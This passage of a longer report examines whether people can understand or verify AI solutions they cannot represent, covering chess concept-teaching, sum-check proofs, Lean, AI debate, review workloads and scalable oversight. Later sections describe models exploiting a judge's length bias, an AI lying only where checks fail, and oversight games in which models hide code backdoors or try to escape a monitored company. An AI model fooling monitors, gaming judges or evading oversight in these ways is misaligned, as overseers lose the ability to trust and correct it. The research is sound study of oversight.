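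People can take shortcuts similar to the ones these machines took. Suppose AlphaZero's choice agrees with ordinary good play in 70 of 100 test positions. A strong player who has learnt nothing from the lesson could score 70, and only the other 30 positions would show whether the player has the concept.

Something like this happened in Schut and colleagues' study. Before any lesson, one grandmaster chose the same pawn advance as AlphaZero, but later said they hadn't thought of the quiet queen move that was part of AlphaZero's plan. The scoring also erred in the other direction. After the lesson, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else, which counted as a wrong answer. Researchers could catch both errors by asking for the plan as well as the move.

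Prediction can't be the measure if nobody can find out the machine's own value for a new case. Kim and colleagues would then look at results, such as whether a chess player's rating goes up. Results are easier to observe, but they are less direct evidence that the player has grasped the concept, since a rating can rise for many other reasons.

### Evidence that fits both claims

People often support the strong claim with observations that would be just as likely if the weak claim were true. By Bayes' theorem, such observations don't change the relative odds of the two claims.

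Surprise at a machine's solution doesn't show that people can't learn it. Among the 600 people in Brinkmann and colleagues' human-only groups, only one found the best strategy, and four others learnt it from that person. But in all 15 groups that started with three machine players, at least one person in the next generation learnt it, and nine of the groups kept it to the end. The machines' main advantage was practice, as they got through 1,000 networks in the five minutes that people needed for six.

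Experts' bafflement is no better as evidence if nobody has tried to teach them. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) mentions research suggesting that AI systems use abstract concepts that are "not immediately transparent to human observers". The word "immediately" leaves open whether the observers could learn those concepts later. The masters who couldn't win with a queen against a rook were baffled too, and other players then learnt how.

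A system can get superhuman scores from speed, calculation or ideas that people could learn, so the scores alone don't show that its solutions are out of human reach. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) starts from chess engines, whose moves we trust because they win, and warns of scientific theories "that no human mind can truly comprehend". But world champions have learnt something from AlphaZero, so the chess comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The warning is more plausible as a prediction that researchers will stop taking the time to understand such theories.

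An AI's findings may also be hard to explain because we lack the vocabulary. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests that AI systems might make discoveries using new kinds of mathematics, which they could share with each other but not explain to us. It mentions experiments in which cooperating programs drifted away from ordinary language into codes of their own. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes one such experiment, in which programs that had learnt human language drifted away from it once they were trained only to succeed at a task. Extra constraints on their language could limit the drift. We would therefore expect an unreadable code whenever training doesn't reward readability, whether or not people could learn the code. New human mathematics also starts without a vocabulary. For example, nobody had a word for a derivative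 before calculus.

### Whether any solution looks closed

Pierucci and colleagues come closest to proposing a search for specific cases. They ask whether language models use distinctions "for which no adequate concept exists within the human conceptual repertoire", which they call "xeno-representations". A candidate would have three signs: researchers can repeatedly find the same structure in the model, changing it reliably affects what the model does, and attempts to describe it produce weak or inconsistent labels.

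They imagine, for example, a single feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. People might call this "expectation violation", but the model's category could be more precise. All their examples are hypothetical, and some are easy to describe, such as a feature that makes words far apart in a text more likely to share a letter.

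The word "repertoire" could mean the concepts people have now or all those they could ever form. Pierucci and colleagues say their idea goes beyond discoveries that people could understand once they had seen them, which suggests the strong claim. But a feature's poor fit with existing labels shows only that people lack a concept for it now, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that a candidate feature may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation. Only a teaching test could show whether people can learn to predict when the feature is active.

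Like Hofweber, Pierucci and colleagues also argue that there are more possible distinctions than finite descriptions. This holds only for a network with infinitely many states, which no real network has. They agree that the model doesn't use most of these distinctions, and that only experiments can show whether it uses any that people can't describe.

Most methods for studying a model's internals start with a concept that people already have, such as refusal or deception, and look for it in the activations. Researchers who search this way will mostly find familiar concepts, even if the model also contains unfamiliar ones. So their success is weak evidence that humans can represent everything in the model.

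The obvious place to look for a concept humans can't learn is among the AlphaZero concepts that researchers have tried and failed to teach. One grandmaster found the right move in a puzzle before the lesson, then missed AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle for the same concept afterwards. The move was a pawn advance that gained space when most players would have tried to win back material. Schut and colleagues write that the concept "may be inherently difficult and require further examples to learn", but more examples would help only if the concept is learnable. A single player with a fixed amount of time was quite likely to fail whether or not the concept is learnable, so this failure should barely change the odds between the strong and weak claims.

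No experiment so far gives much support to the strong claim about a specific solution, and nobody seems to have run the full test described above on a machine's concept. The chess ending with a rook and knight against two knights would suit this test because its tablebase could supply new positions for every teacher and notation the researchers tried. If learners still stopped improving, that would suggest the ending has no summary people can use, not that they lack a concept, since a beginner can follow any single line of play.

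## Checking a solution that one does not understand

Someone who never understands the 262 moves of the rook-and-knight ending can still play them through on a board and see that they end in mate. People who supervise an AI may often be in a similar position. They need to know whether a solution is good enough to use, which can be much easier to find out than why it works. So people might be able to check a solution even if the strong claim is true of it.

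### Ways to check a chess ending

Playing out the moves is an easy way to test the outcome, but one win shows only that White can mate against the replies Black happened to make. Outcome tests also tend to miss rare failures. A design that fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses would pass all of 1,000 tests about 90 per cent of the time.

A checker can also verify a solution step by step. Suppose a tablebase lists a position as mate in 50. White must then have a move after which every Black reply leads to a position listed as mate in 49 or fewer. Anyone who knows the rules can check this entry against the entries for those positions. If all the entries for won positions pass this check, White can force a win from each of them, though the checker has learnt nothing about how to play the ending.

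Instead of reading the table, the checker could play Black against the program that uses it and see whether White still wins. A beginner would learn little from this, because the program might beat a beginner even from a position that good defence would save. A second program of equal strength would be a better opponent. A win against an opponent that could refute the claim is much stronger evidence, and the person watching still needs to know only the rules.

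### Questioning a solver that knows more

Beginners ask poor questions at chess, but in some problems random questions serve a checker very well. In an interactive proof, a checker with little computing power questions a prover that has far more and may be lying. The computer scientists Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced one example, the sum-check protocol, around 1990.

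Take the formula g(x, y) = 2x + xy + 3. The prover claims that its values add up to 17 over the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1. (The values are 3, 3, 5 and 6.) The checker could easily add four numbers, but the method also works when there are far too many to add:

1. The prover adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1, and sends the resulting formula in x, which is 5x + 6.
2. The checker tries x = 0 and x = 1, and confirms that 6 + 11 = 17.
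3. The checker picks a random number, say x = 4, which gives 26. The prover must now show that g(4, y) adds up to 26 over y = 0 and y = 1.
4. The prover sends 11 + 4y, and the checker confirms that 11 + 15 = 26.
5. The checker picks y = 7, for which 11 + 4y is 39. It then works out g(4, 7) for itself, gets 8 + 28 + 3 = 39, and accepts the claim.

If the prover lies and claims a total of 18, it has to send a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 18, such as 6x + 6. This differs from the true formula, 5x + 6, and two different straight lines cross at most once, in this case at x = 0. At x = 4 the false formula gives 30 instead of 26, so the prover has to defend a second false total. It might send 13 + 4y, whose values at 0 and 1 are 13 and 17, which add up to 30. At y = 7 that formula gives 41, but the checker works out 39 and rejects the claim. The prover gets away with the lie only if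 the checker picks a point where a false line crosses the true one. If the checker picks each number at random from a million possibilities, the chance of this over both rounds is at most two in a million.

With n variables, the sum has 2ⁿ terms, but the checker needs only n rounds. For 100 variables, a computer adding a billion terms per second would take about 40 trillion years to add all 1.3 × 10³⁰ or so. The checker would need 100 rounds, each with a short formula as long as g contains no high powers, and would evaluate g only once. The prover still has to compute the full sum or know a shortcut.

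At the end, the checker is almost certain of the total but has no idea why it comes out that way. It has recognised that a solution works without representing it.

The method requires the claim to be stated in exact formal terms. Both sides must agree on what g is, and the checker must be able to calculate its value at any point. Nobody has such a formula for "this drug is safe" or "this plan will leave the country better off". People could write a formula to represent the plan, but the proof would then be about the formula, and somebody would still have to judge whether it matched the plan.

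### Proofs that nobody has read

Mathematicians make formal claims all the time, and for fifty years some of their proofs have been too long for anyone to read. The best known is the proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. As Asvin G. recounts, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed in 1976 that any counterexample would have to contain one of 1,482 arrangements of countries. A computer then spent over a thousand hours confirming that none of these could occur in a smallest counterexample. In 1997 another group reduced the list to 633 arrangements, still far too many to check comfortably by hand.

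Mathematicians accepted the computer proof of the four color theorem grudgingly. Asvin G. thinks they were unhappy because no human could survey the key step, not because they doubted the computer's accuracy, so more checking couldn't answer their complaint. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a version that a proof assistant verified in full. This removed most of the remaining doubt about whether the theorem was true, but gave people no shorter explanation of why it was true.

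A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Lean is the proof assistant that mathematicians now use most widely with AI. Asvin G. imagines an AI that proves the Riemann hypothesis in 10,000 pages of Lean. Every step is correct, but the proof contains no reusable idea and no insight into why the hypothesis is true. He writes that this proof is entirely sufficient if the purpose of mathematics is to establish which statements are true, but that something essential is missing if the purpose is to understand them. The proof would therefore be enough for an overseer who only wants to know whether to rely on the result.

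People still have to check that the formal statement in Lean means what they intended. For example, Lean's ordinary whole numbers don't include negatives, and subtraction stops at zero, so "3 − 5 = 0" is a theorem. Someone who forgot this could state a conjecture in a form that is trivially true and receive a flawless proof of it. A theorem can also have assumptions that nothing satisfies, in which case any conclusion follows. To catch such mistakes, a person has to read and understand the statement and its definitions, which may fill a page, but not the 10,000 pages of proof.

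These questions became pressing on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. Most results took about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science. A group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

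About 42 per cent of the main results have a version in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). People have to check the rest by reading them. If each manuscript took one referee a month, all 722 would take that referee sixty years. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that within a day OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Lean would have rejected a proof with a sign error in one of its steps. The corrections are little evidence of how many errors remain, since few people can have read much of the collection in a day.

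Even specialists find these solutions hard to read. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". This fits the weak claim at least as well as the strong one, because bad writing can make an ordinary idea impossible to follow. OpenAI had people edit one of the manuscripts for readability, and the Free Press Journal reports that the company will fund workshops on understanding the major results. Those workshops could also serve as teaching tests if the experts then tried the methods on new problems.

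The same mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model, about the papers, and its reply described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". That may be right, but an AI's assessment of a proof is not a formal check. A model's confidence can be misleading, as an earlier test showed. For First Proof, 11 mathematicians set ten research problems whose solutions they had never published. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that AI systems produced confident proofs of all ten in the mathematicians' own trials, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI then entered its own attempts and at one point believed that at least six were probably correct, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in one of the six.

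### Setting two solvers against each other

Most claims that an overseer cares about have no version in Lean. AI safety via debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to work for these claims too. Two AIs of equal ability argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one, so that AIs trained to win debates will learn to tell the truth.

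Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe an example in which an AI writes a large change to a program. A second AI claims that one function will return a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a single step, which relies on a software library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library the company is running. The judge can look this up without understanding anything else about the program.

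The judge may need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate about the result of a computation made up of logic gates, each of which turns two bits into one. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate. The other, Bob, either accepts the whole list or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's name, looks up its two inputs and its output, and checks that one step. With m gates, the judge reads at most log₂ m + 3 bits, which is about 33 bits for a computation with a billion gates.

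Brown-Cohen and his co-authors prove that something similar holds for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. These include all the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But the proof assumes that both debaters are all-powerful, so Bob always finds the error if there is one. Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where.

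### Flaws that neither side can locate

Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. She divides the possible factors into two ranges and claims that there are none from 2 to 45 and none from 46 to 89. (A number that isn't prime must have a prime factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 90.) Bob can show with a quick test that 8,051 isn't prime, but the test doesn't give the factors. He therefore knows that one of Alice's two claims is false, but to tell which one, he has to find the factor 83, which is easy for a number this small. If the number were the product of two 300-digit primes, no known method would let either debater find a factor, although the quick test would still work.

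This is an obfuscated argument. The conclusion is false and both debaters know it, but neither can locate the flaw. If the judge picks steps to check at random, nearly all of them will be sound. The judge can't reject every long argument either, because some true conclusions need long arguments, and a dishonest opponent can always say that there must be a mistake somewhere. The problem isn't limited to cryptography. When people debated physics questions in an early trial of the method, the dishonest side could often build arguments like this.

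One reply is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge, so that nothing stays hidden. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be far too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own computation is short.

In prover-estimator debate, the newer proposal by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true instead of finding the flaw. Alice then picks a part and claims that his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller parts until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

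Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten parts. Exactly one part is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob can answer that one must be false and that each is equally likely to be false. He is then certain that the whole claim is false, although he gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being true. To earn much of a reward, Alice would have to pick a part where his estimate is badly wrong. But she doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she will probably pick a true part, for which 90 per cent is only slightly too low.

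Bob could abuse this by casting a little doubt on every part of a true claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts have only a small effect on the conclusion. They give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies have found to work. If each study has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that errors overturn the majority is at most 4 per cent, however many studies there are. A chain of 1,000 steps that all have to be right is much less stable. If each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of error, the chain is almost certain to fail.

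The protocol may reject a correct argument if the argument is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because an honest Bob can still win, on average, against a false argument. They suggest using Lean for long chains of exact reasoning and debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Their guarantee applies to the debaters' average rewards in training, so an individual debate can still end in the wrong verdict. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability, which has since been fixed.

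### Experiments with debate

The theory assumes that the judge is reliable on the last small question. Experiments test what happens when judges make mistakes, and the early results were mixed. Debate helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, which suggests that some of the benefit came from quoting evidence. When the judge could see everything, debate often did little better than letting the judge answer alone.

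Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI argued for one of the statements, accuracy didn't improve (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after). So having an opponent seems to matter, but even after the debate people did only moderately better than chance. A voting system that combined several judges was the most accurate, at 65.3 per cent.

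Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. Their statistical test doesn't support this (p = 1.0), so the rise could easily be chance. AI judges gained less consistently than people. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that fall could also be chance.

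Some of the variation between AI judges may depend on whether the critic knows more than the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model propose solutions to programming and logic problems and another criticise them, while a weaker model judged whether they were correct. Adding the critic clearly helped in three of five pairings, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement over a single critique. Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, so they treat their explanation, that a critic helps when it knows more than the judge, as a hypothesis.

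Debate is also meant to shape how an AI behaves, so it must be used in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. When the model was rewarded just for convincing the judge, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. When a critic was added, the judge's decisions stayed about as reliable as before. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the correct answers. With the critic, accuracy did not fall after its peak.

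This worked only because the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, its critiques kept getting longer and it won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained with debate will probably learn to fool the judge unless someone restricts them. They also acknowledge that a short limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle point, which matters here because the most important flaws in a solution nobody understands may well be subtle.

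### Whether checking is easier than finding

Debate and the other methods of checking rely on the assumption that evaluating a solution is easier than producing one. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI when he wrote *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, says this holds across many domains, including alignment research itself. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* he gives the example of a language model that writes a whole codebase. People are bad at finding subtle bugs in code, but if a second model points to a possible bug, they can much more easily tell whether it is real.

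Everyday examples support him. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, notes that a sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but anyone can quickly see that it works. The twenty-digit lock is an even more extreme case.

John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, thinks such examples mislead us because of how people choose them. The intuition that checking is easier than solving comes largely from the problems computer scientists call NP, which are defined, roughly, as those whose solutions are easy to check. Outside that class, checking can be harder than solving. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Turing proved that no general method can check whether a given program will. The website is also a weaker example than it looks, because a visitor can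 see that the pages load but not whether an intruder could read everyone's messages.

Wentworth similarly argues that buyers often fail to notice that a product is badly designed because they don't know what to look for. If we hand work over to an AI, we will get the properties we can easily verify, and he doubts that those include everything we need. A programmer can also keep to techniques they understand, whereas a reviewer has to deal with whatever the author used. This matters especially for machine solutions, which may rely on concepts new to the reviewer.

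Leike's defenders reply that he claimed only that checking is easier than finding, not that it is easy. A keyboard with a hidden flaw is a counterexample only if designing a better one would be easier than noticing the flaw. They add that an overseer doesn't have to judge every possible solution. If overseers ask for a program that stops and get one whose behaviour depends on an unsolved maths problem, they can send it back and ask for a simpler one.

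The second reply is more useful for oversight. Leike may be right that checking a solution is easier than finding one, but an overseer needs a check that fits the available time and covers the properties that matter. A check can be far easier than finding the solution and still not meet these requirements. Being able to send a solution back helps whenever some good solution is easy to check, but the overseer then gives up all the good solutions that nobody can present in a checkable form. Even alignment research may face this problem. The *video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* emphasises that some parts of it seem easier to evaluate than others.

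### A plan that resists every check

Checks work worst when harm is late or irreversible, or when describing it requires concepts people lack. Suppose an AI designs a microbe that removes a pollutant from rivers. The microbe works as promised, but over twenty years it displaces other microbes that fish depend on, and by then nobody can remove it.

A test of the outcome would go well, because the pollutant disappears within weeks and the fish in the trial pond are healthy. A twenty-year trial would help if the pond were enough like a river, but few people would wait that long, and they would first have to suspect that they needed to. Ordinary trial and error doesn't help, because the first clear sign of failure comes after the damage is permanent.

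Biologists could verify the steps by confirming what each of the microbe's genes does. They could be right about every gene and still miss the harm, because it comes from how thousands of species interact and not from any one gene. A formal proof would need an exact statement of what it means for a river to stay healthy, and nobody has one. People could prove something about a computer model of the river, but the model might leave out the species that matter.

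The remaining checks are to question the AI and to set another one against it. If the designer doesn't know about the harm, even an honest answer from it will be wrong. A rival that does know can at least tell the judge that the fish will die in twenty years. People have the concepts to understand that claim, but they may have no way to follow the reason for it if that reason depends on patterns in microbial communities that no biologist has a name for. This is a form of the ontology mismatch in the story of the diamond and the vault. The designer can reply that the rival has produced no evidence, and the two will look equally credible to the judge. The judge would be even worse off if the rival had only a general suspicion, because then neither AI could say where the flaw was.

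The judge could check the rival's record. If 90 of its last 100 warnings about shorter-term effects came true, the judge has reason to take this one seriously even though nobody can follow it. But success over weeks is limited evidence about forecasts for twenty years. An AI that wanted to block a good plan, or to get a bad one approved, could also tell the truth about everything people could check and lie only when it mattered.

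People can also refuse any plan that they can neither test in time nor reverse. That protects them from this microbe, but they would have to refuse a harmless one for the same reason, and the river would stay polluted.

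## Whether oversight can keep pace under each claim

How often overseers would have to refuse a plan like the river microbe depends partly on whether the strong or the weak claim is true of it. If the strong claim is true, no amount of training, time or software will let people judge the design directly, so they can only rely on indirect checks or decline to use it. If the weak claim is true, people can also come to understand the design with enough training, time or software. Oversight can then keep pace if people's capacity to review AI's work grows as fast as the work itself.

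If the weak claim is true, a government that doubled its budget for training reviewers would help them understand more of the solutions they were given. If the strong claim is true of some solutions, the extra money would not help reviewers understand those.

### A race between two growth rates

Suppose the work that people need to understand doubles every d months, and their capacity to review it, with all their aids, doubles every r months. If they can just keep up at the start, then after t months the new work for each unit of capacity is

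2^(t/d) / 2^(t/r) = 2^(t/d − t/r)

If d = 4, r = 12 and t = 24, the work doubles six times in two years and grows 64-fold, while capacity doubles twice and grows fourfold. Each unit of capacity then faces 16 times as much work, so reviewers who once read everything can read only about 6 per cent of it. After five years each unit faces 1,024 times as much work, and reviewers can read less than 0.1 per cent.

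The weak claim is true of every solution in this example, but reviewers would miss a dangerous design they had not read as surely as one that no human could represent. Their one advantage is that they can choose which designs to study, so a good way of picking out the dangerous ones could help more than adding many reviewers.

With d = 4 and r = 12, the ratio doubles every six months. The table gives its value after two years if one thing changes.

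| Change | New work per unit of capacity after 24 months |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Reviewers become ten times faster, once | 1.6 |
| Capacity doubles every 6 months | 4 |
| Work doubles every 7 months | 2.7 |
| Work doubles every 12 months | 1 |
| Only one output in 16 needs human understanding | 1 |

A single improvement helps only temporarily. Even with the tenfold gain in speed, the ratio would be back at 16 in about 20 months. The last row has the same weakness, since the share of outputs that people try to understand would have to keep halving every six months.

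Developers could also agree to lengthen d. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. In the model, a slowdown that raised d to 12 months would hold the ratio steady but would not reduce any existing backlog.

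### How fast the work grows

The best-known measure of what AI systems can do on their own is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on the same tasks to find the task length, measured in human time, at which the model should succeed half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

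More recent estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. In May 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calculated 4.2 months from METR's data, or 4 months with the newest model included. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also gives a February estimate of 4.7 months for its own cybersecurity tasks, but two later models substantially exceeded that trend. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, gives roughly four months.

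METR updated its tests in November with longer, more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and puts the doubling time at 3.6 months. With d = 3.6, the ratio after two years would be 25 instead of 16, so even a small error in d matters.

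The errors may be large. METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. AISI had only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. METR's post on the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

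Task length is also only a proxy for the work that overseers have to understand. It measures how long a person would take to do the task, and checking the result could take much less time or much more. It also leaves out volume. METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, but a reviewer would still have to read 1,000 answers.

METR also built its main set of tasks so that a computer could score them. The trend therefore comes mostly from work that people can check without understanding it, and models seem to do worse where scoring takes judgement. In one of the new tests, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

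Some critics think the horizons are a poor guide to ordinary work. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that new data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If he is right, d may be well over four months for the work that most needs human judgement.

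But d could also shrink. The Indian Express reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. Benchmark scores aren't task lengths, but if d fell from four months to two, the ratio after two years would be 1,024.

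### How fast review capacity grows

Review capacity has no standard measure like the time horizon. Some of the best evidence comes from software companies, where one programmer usually reviews another's changes before they go into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. Midway through that period, the company set out to double each engineer's output with AI.

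By April 2026 the developers were submitting 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer's load doubled. If both numbers grew exponentially over those 13 or 14 months, the number of changes doubled about every eight months and the number of reviewers about every 23. At those rates the load per reviewer would reach about 3.6 times its original level after two years. That growth is slower than in the example with d = 4, but reviewers would still fall further behind.

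The company shifted much of its reviewing to AI. The share of changes with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers also commented less often, on about 39 per cent of changes at the start and 21 per cent at the end. Most of their additional reviews were approvals without comment.

Reviewers can do more work and still see a smaller share of what the machines produce. The share of changes that were carefully reviewed fell from 39 to 21 per cent, but the total more than tripled, so the number carefully reviewed grew to about 1.7 times what it had been. Over the same period, the number of changes that went through without any written human comment roughly quadrupled.

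He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence that the company could safely review less. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss undetected defects, security incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain, which are also the problems a careful reader would be most useful for finding. The company was unusually committed to AI, so its experience may not be typical.

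Scientific publishing may be heading the same way. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) says that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle. Kostakos expects AI to end up both writing and reviewing papers. In both fields, people seem to run short of reading time long before they meet an idea that no human could represent.

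### Weak overseers and strong systems

Counting reviewers doesn't tell us how well a weaker overseer can catch a stronger system that is trying to deceive it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with language models in four games. In each game a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini":

- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
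- In Debate, the Guard is the judge and the Houdinis are the debaters.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program that still passes its tests, and the Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, a simulated AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

Every model got one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, based on how often it won. If the Houdini's rating in a game is E_H and the Guard's is E_G, the Guard's chance of winning is

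1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower wins about one game in 11. Engels and colleagues then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

In Debate, greater general ability made judges better but did not make debaters better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis gained more from it than their overseers did, but only because stronger models were more likely to produce a working backdoor. They hid working backdoors no better than weaker models did.

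Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how well "nested" oversight would work, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each have a 70 per cent chance of success have a 49 per cent chance overall. When the final system was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the estimated success rates with the best number of steps were 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code, 9.4 per cent in Wargames and 51.7 per cent in Debate, where a judge who guessed would get 50 per cent. Success rates generally fell further as the gap widened.

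The risk of losing control accumulates with each new generation of AI. If overseers had a 90 per cent chance of keeping control of each one, and any failure was permanent, their chance of still having control after seven generations would be about 48 per cent.

These estimates come from simple games, and the models acted deceptively only because the researchers had asked them to. All the players were AIs whose abilities stayed fixed. A Guard that missed a backdoor was never taught what to look for and then allowed to try again, so its failure fits both the weak claim and the strong one.

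An older idea is that overseers might not need to judge every answer correctly. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes research on "weak-to-strong generalization", which tests whether a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers can outperform the weaker model. In the original experiments, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. With some help from the training method, GPT-4 nearly matched GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It did much better than the weaker model, but not as well as it could with correct labels.

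Training a strong student model on a teacher's labels can work if the teacher's mistakes are scattered. If the teacher mislabels one example in five at random, no simple rule fits the mistakes, so the student may learn the correct rule and do better than the teacher. But if the teacher marks every long answer as correct, the student can learn that rule instead. People who lack a concept tend to make the same kind of mistake each time, so the method is least reliable for solutions that depend on that concept.

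Later results are mixed. *Confirmation bias* mentions many cases in which small, specialised checkers improved a strong model in some respect. But the model that Kenton and colleagues rewarded only for convincing a weaker judge became less accurate as training went on.

### AI assistants as overseers

The obvious way to raise human capacity is to have one AI explain or check the work of another. If the assistants improved as fast as the systems they checked, r could become as short as d and the ratio would stop growing. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) provides some early evidence that even a poor assistant helps. People who could chat with an unreliable model did substantially better than both the model alone and people without it.

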